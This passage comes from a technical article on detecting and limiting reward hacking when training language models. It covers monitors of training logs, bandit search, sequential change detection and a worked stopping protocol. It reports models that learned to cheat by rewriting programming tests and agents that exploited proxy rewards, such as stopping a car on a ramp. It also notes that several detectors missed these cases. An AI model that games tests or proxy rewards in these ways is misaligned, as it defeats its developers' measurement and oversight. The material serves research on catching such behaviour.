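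Wang and colleagues compared how often the planted feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Exploitation generally began sooner in runs where the feature was more common in successful answers relative to unsuccessful ones. The rank correlation across the six runs is −0.83, which is suggestive but could be chance (p ≈ 0.06). The comparison also requires knowing which feature to look for.

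They used these runs to test detectors that read the training logs but not the separate scores. The best was an AI agent that compared early and late answers, then narrowed down the step where the exploit began, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged steps one at a time each missed three of the six cases. The agent had logs that included later steps, so this is not evidence that it would give a timely warning. All six runs contained an exploit, so the comparison doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The two runs without an exploit could be used to measure it.

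A plan for finding turning points can only be tested on a control run that has one. On benchmarks for the training task, four of the six exploiting models finished with scores below their starting model's, and two finished slightly above.

### Choosing the next dose from the results so far

When labels arrive a few at a time, earlier results can guide the choice of what to measure next. In one version of this problem, called a bandit, a chooser repeatedly picks one of several options, gets a noisy result, and tries to lose as little as possible compared with always picking the best option. In a unimodal bandit, the average result rises to a single peak across the options and then falls, which suits a list of possible values of n.

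*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence for Unimodal Bandits* (2021) gives an algorithm that samples only the option that currently looks best and its neighbors. A limit proved by Combes and Proutiere, which *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits* (2021) restates, explains why that is enough. For results that are either success or failure, the unavoidable loss over T measurements grows as log T times the sum of

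(μ\* − μ)/KL(μ, μ\*)

over the best option's neighbors. Here μ\* is the best option's success rate, μ is the neighbor's, and KL(μ, μ\*) is the divergence between the two. More distant options don't appear in the sum, so in the long run searching ten values of n costs no more than searching three.

When the peak is flat, the theory's long-run results may take a very large number of measurements to apply. If 60% of answers pass at the best n and 58% at a neighboring value, the theory requires about 11,000 measurements of that neighbor when T is 10,000, which is more than the total. But choosing the neighbor by mistake lowers the pass rate by only 2 percentage points. Bandit methods are therefore better suited to a developer who wants to deliver good answers while collecting ratings than to one who has to report where the turning point is. *Unimodal Bandits without Smoothness* (2014) covers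 continuous ranges, such as λ in soft best-of-n. *Unimodal Bandits* (2014) suggests discarding some options at the start if there are nearly as many options as measurements.

A search that tests only neighboring doses fails if the curve has two peaks. In the counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, it would settle near n = 15 and never try n = 10,000. Using a tenth of the labels on distant doses would guard against this. In a training run, the search can return to any saved model but can't test later ones until they have been trained.

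Drug trials face that restriction too, since doctors raise doses gradually. In the traditional cancer trial, doctors seek the highest tolerated dose. They treat three patients and raise the dose if none has a severe side effect. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose. If two or more do, they stop and go back a level. Seeking the highest tolerated dose makes sense only if more drug always means more benefit. In newer designs, doctors record benefit and side effects separately, update a model of both after each small group, and give the next group the dose with the best estimated balance, without skipping untested levels.

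Choosing a KL budget because nothing has visibly gone wrong is like choosing the highest dose that patients tolerate in a drug trial. To imitate the newer trials, a developer could raise the budget in steps and record a measure of harm separately from the gold score. That measure could be overclaiming, which Yang and colleagues measure as the share of rubric criteria that the cheap judge marks as satisfied but the gold judge rejects.

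### Looking many times

A developer who tests for a decline after every evaluation has many chances to raise a false alarm. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level and no true decline, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each test instead repeats the same comparison on all the labels collected so far, the tests share data and the probability is about 25%, still far above the intended 5%.

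The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of looks. With twenty looks, each test must be significant at the 0.25% level, which takes 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.6. Keeping the same power then takes about 2.2 times as many labels per look. Fewer looks need a smaller correction, which is another reason to space them logarithmically. A developer can instead require significant results at the 5% level in two consecutive looks, each with fresh labels. Twenty looks contain 19 such pairs, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 19 × 0.0025, or just under 5%.

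Neither rule detects a slow decline well, because each uses only one or two looks at a time. Sequential change detection adds up evidence across looks. The usual method is the cumulative sum. At each look, the developer calculates how many standard errors the score is below a baseline, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total that resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. Setting the alarm at a total of 4 gives about one false alarm in 340 looks, or roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm in twenty looks. If performance drops by one standard error and stays there, the alarm comes after eight looks on average. Testing each look separately at the 0.25% level would catch that drop within eight looks only a quarter of the time.

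The cumulative sum needs an accurate baseline, because any error in the baseline is added to the sum at every measurement. If the baseline is the best score so far, it is probably too high, and the sum will grow even if performance has plateaued. Before starting the sum, the developer should use fresh labels to remeasure the saved model that got that score.

### Abrupt changes

All the forecasts so far rely on the later part of the curve resembling the earlier part. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, true reward fell as agents became more capable under five of the nine proxy rewards, and in four of these the fall was sudden. In one, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway and earned reward for high average speed. Small models merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, because the other traffic was then never held up and the stopped car had little effect on the average. No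 trend among the small models suggested that this would happen.

Pan and colleagues mostly varied model size rather than training length, so their evidence is most relevant to moving from a small pilot to a large run. They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each of the three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes similar sudden collapses but takes them from earlier work.

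Later experiments with language models show abrupt changes during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that learned to cheat on programming tests in three phases. In the first ten steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they went back to solving the problems. After that, they found a rewrite that worked and mostly cheated. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen cheating declining.

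An exploit can take over suddenly even if nothing about the training changes. Suppose one answer in a million from the reference policy uses an exploit, and its proxy reward is higher than that of all other answers by a fixed amount. Under a tilted policy, the odds of the exploit grow exponentially with the pressure λ, until it is as common as all other answers together. At half the pressure needed to reach that point, it appears in one answer in a thousand, at two-thirds in one in a hundred, and at five-sixths in about one in ten. A few hundred gold labels at the halfway point would probably miss it, and a curve fitted to the average gold reward would show no sign of it.

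However, the log of the exploit's odds rises in a straight line throughout. If a program can recognize the exploit, a developer can count it in the thousands of answers that training generates anyway and extend the line. The starting rate sets only where the line begins, and the slope depends on the training setup. That may be why Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate alone didn't determine when exploits took over. For an exploit that nobody has thought of, the best defense is probably to read the answers with the highest proxy rewards at every check.

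### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer is about to train a model with a cheap AI judge as the proxy and a stronger judge as the gold measure. Assume also that the true curve is R = d(1 − 0.2d) and that the correlation behaves as in the earlier table, although the developer doesn't know this.

1. Write down the rules first. The developer wants to stop before losing 5% of the peak gain, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over six looks, at 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats. Set aside separate prompts for monitoring, for confirmation and for the final measurement.
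2. Run a best-of-n pilot. Generate 8,192 answers to each of 100 prompts and spend 1,000 gold labels in four bands of proxy quantile. The expected gains are 0.90 at n = 10, 1.18 at n = 100 and 1.25 at n = 1,000, each with a standard error of about 0.06. The curve is flattening but hasn't visibly turned. Record the proxy reward at n = 1,000 as a first warning line.
3. Run a positive control. Train a small model with a planted bonus until gold reward has clearly fallen, and apply the monitoring rules of steps 5 to 7 to it (3,600 labels for six looks, plus any confirmation). If they raise no alarm, use more labels per look.
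4. Push three small runs too far. Train them with the real proxy, different random seeds and no KL penalty, with 200 labels at each of the six KL divergences (3,600 labels). Treat the earliest turning point among them as a second warning line.
5. Start the main run. Save models often. At each look, label four answers to each of 150 monitoring prompts and calculate both the average gain and the correlation within prompts. Read the 50 answers with the highest proxy rewards. If a new exploit appears, pause the run whatever the averages show.
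6. Forecast after the look at 4 nats. The expected correlations so far are 0.51, 0.42, 0.31 and 0.14, each with a standard error of 0.05. Extending the line puts the turning point at d = 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.22. A curve fitted to the average gains gives the same answer with a standard error of about 0.29. If the two forecasts disagree badly, the formula or the assumption of a tilted policy is wrong, and the next look should come sooner than planned.
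7. Confirm any negative correlation with fresh labels. At 8 nats the expected correlation is −0.09. The average gain, at 1.23, is still higher than the 1.20 at 4 nats, so the averages alone would let the run continue to 16 nats and lose 36% of the peak gain. Label four answers to each of 450 confirmation prompts, and stop if the correlation is more than 2.4 standard errors below zero. That threshold allows for six looks. The test has about an 85% chance of stopping the run here, at a loss of 2%.
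8. Let one copy of the run continue to 16 nats if computing allows, and label it. This shows whether gold reward really fell after the correlation turned negative, which no experiment has yet established for a method like this.
9. Choose a saved model near the forecast turning point, and prefer a lower KL divergence if two are about equally good. Measure it with 1,000 labels on the final set of prompts, because the scores that led to its selection will tend to be too high.

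The plan uses about 14,000 gold labels, less than half of what Yang and colleagues' schedule needs for one run. The labels would cost about $190 from the AI judge, or $140,000 from human experts at an assumed $10 each. At the expert price, the developer might use an AI judge for steps 3 and 4 and keep the experts for the pilot, the confirmation and the final measurement.
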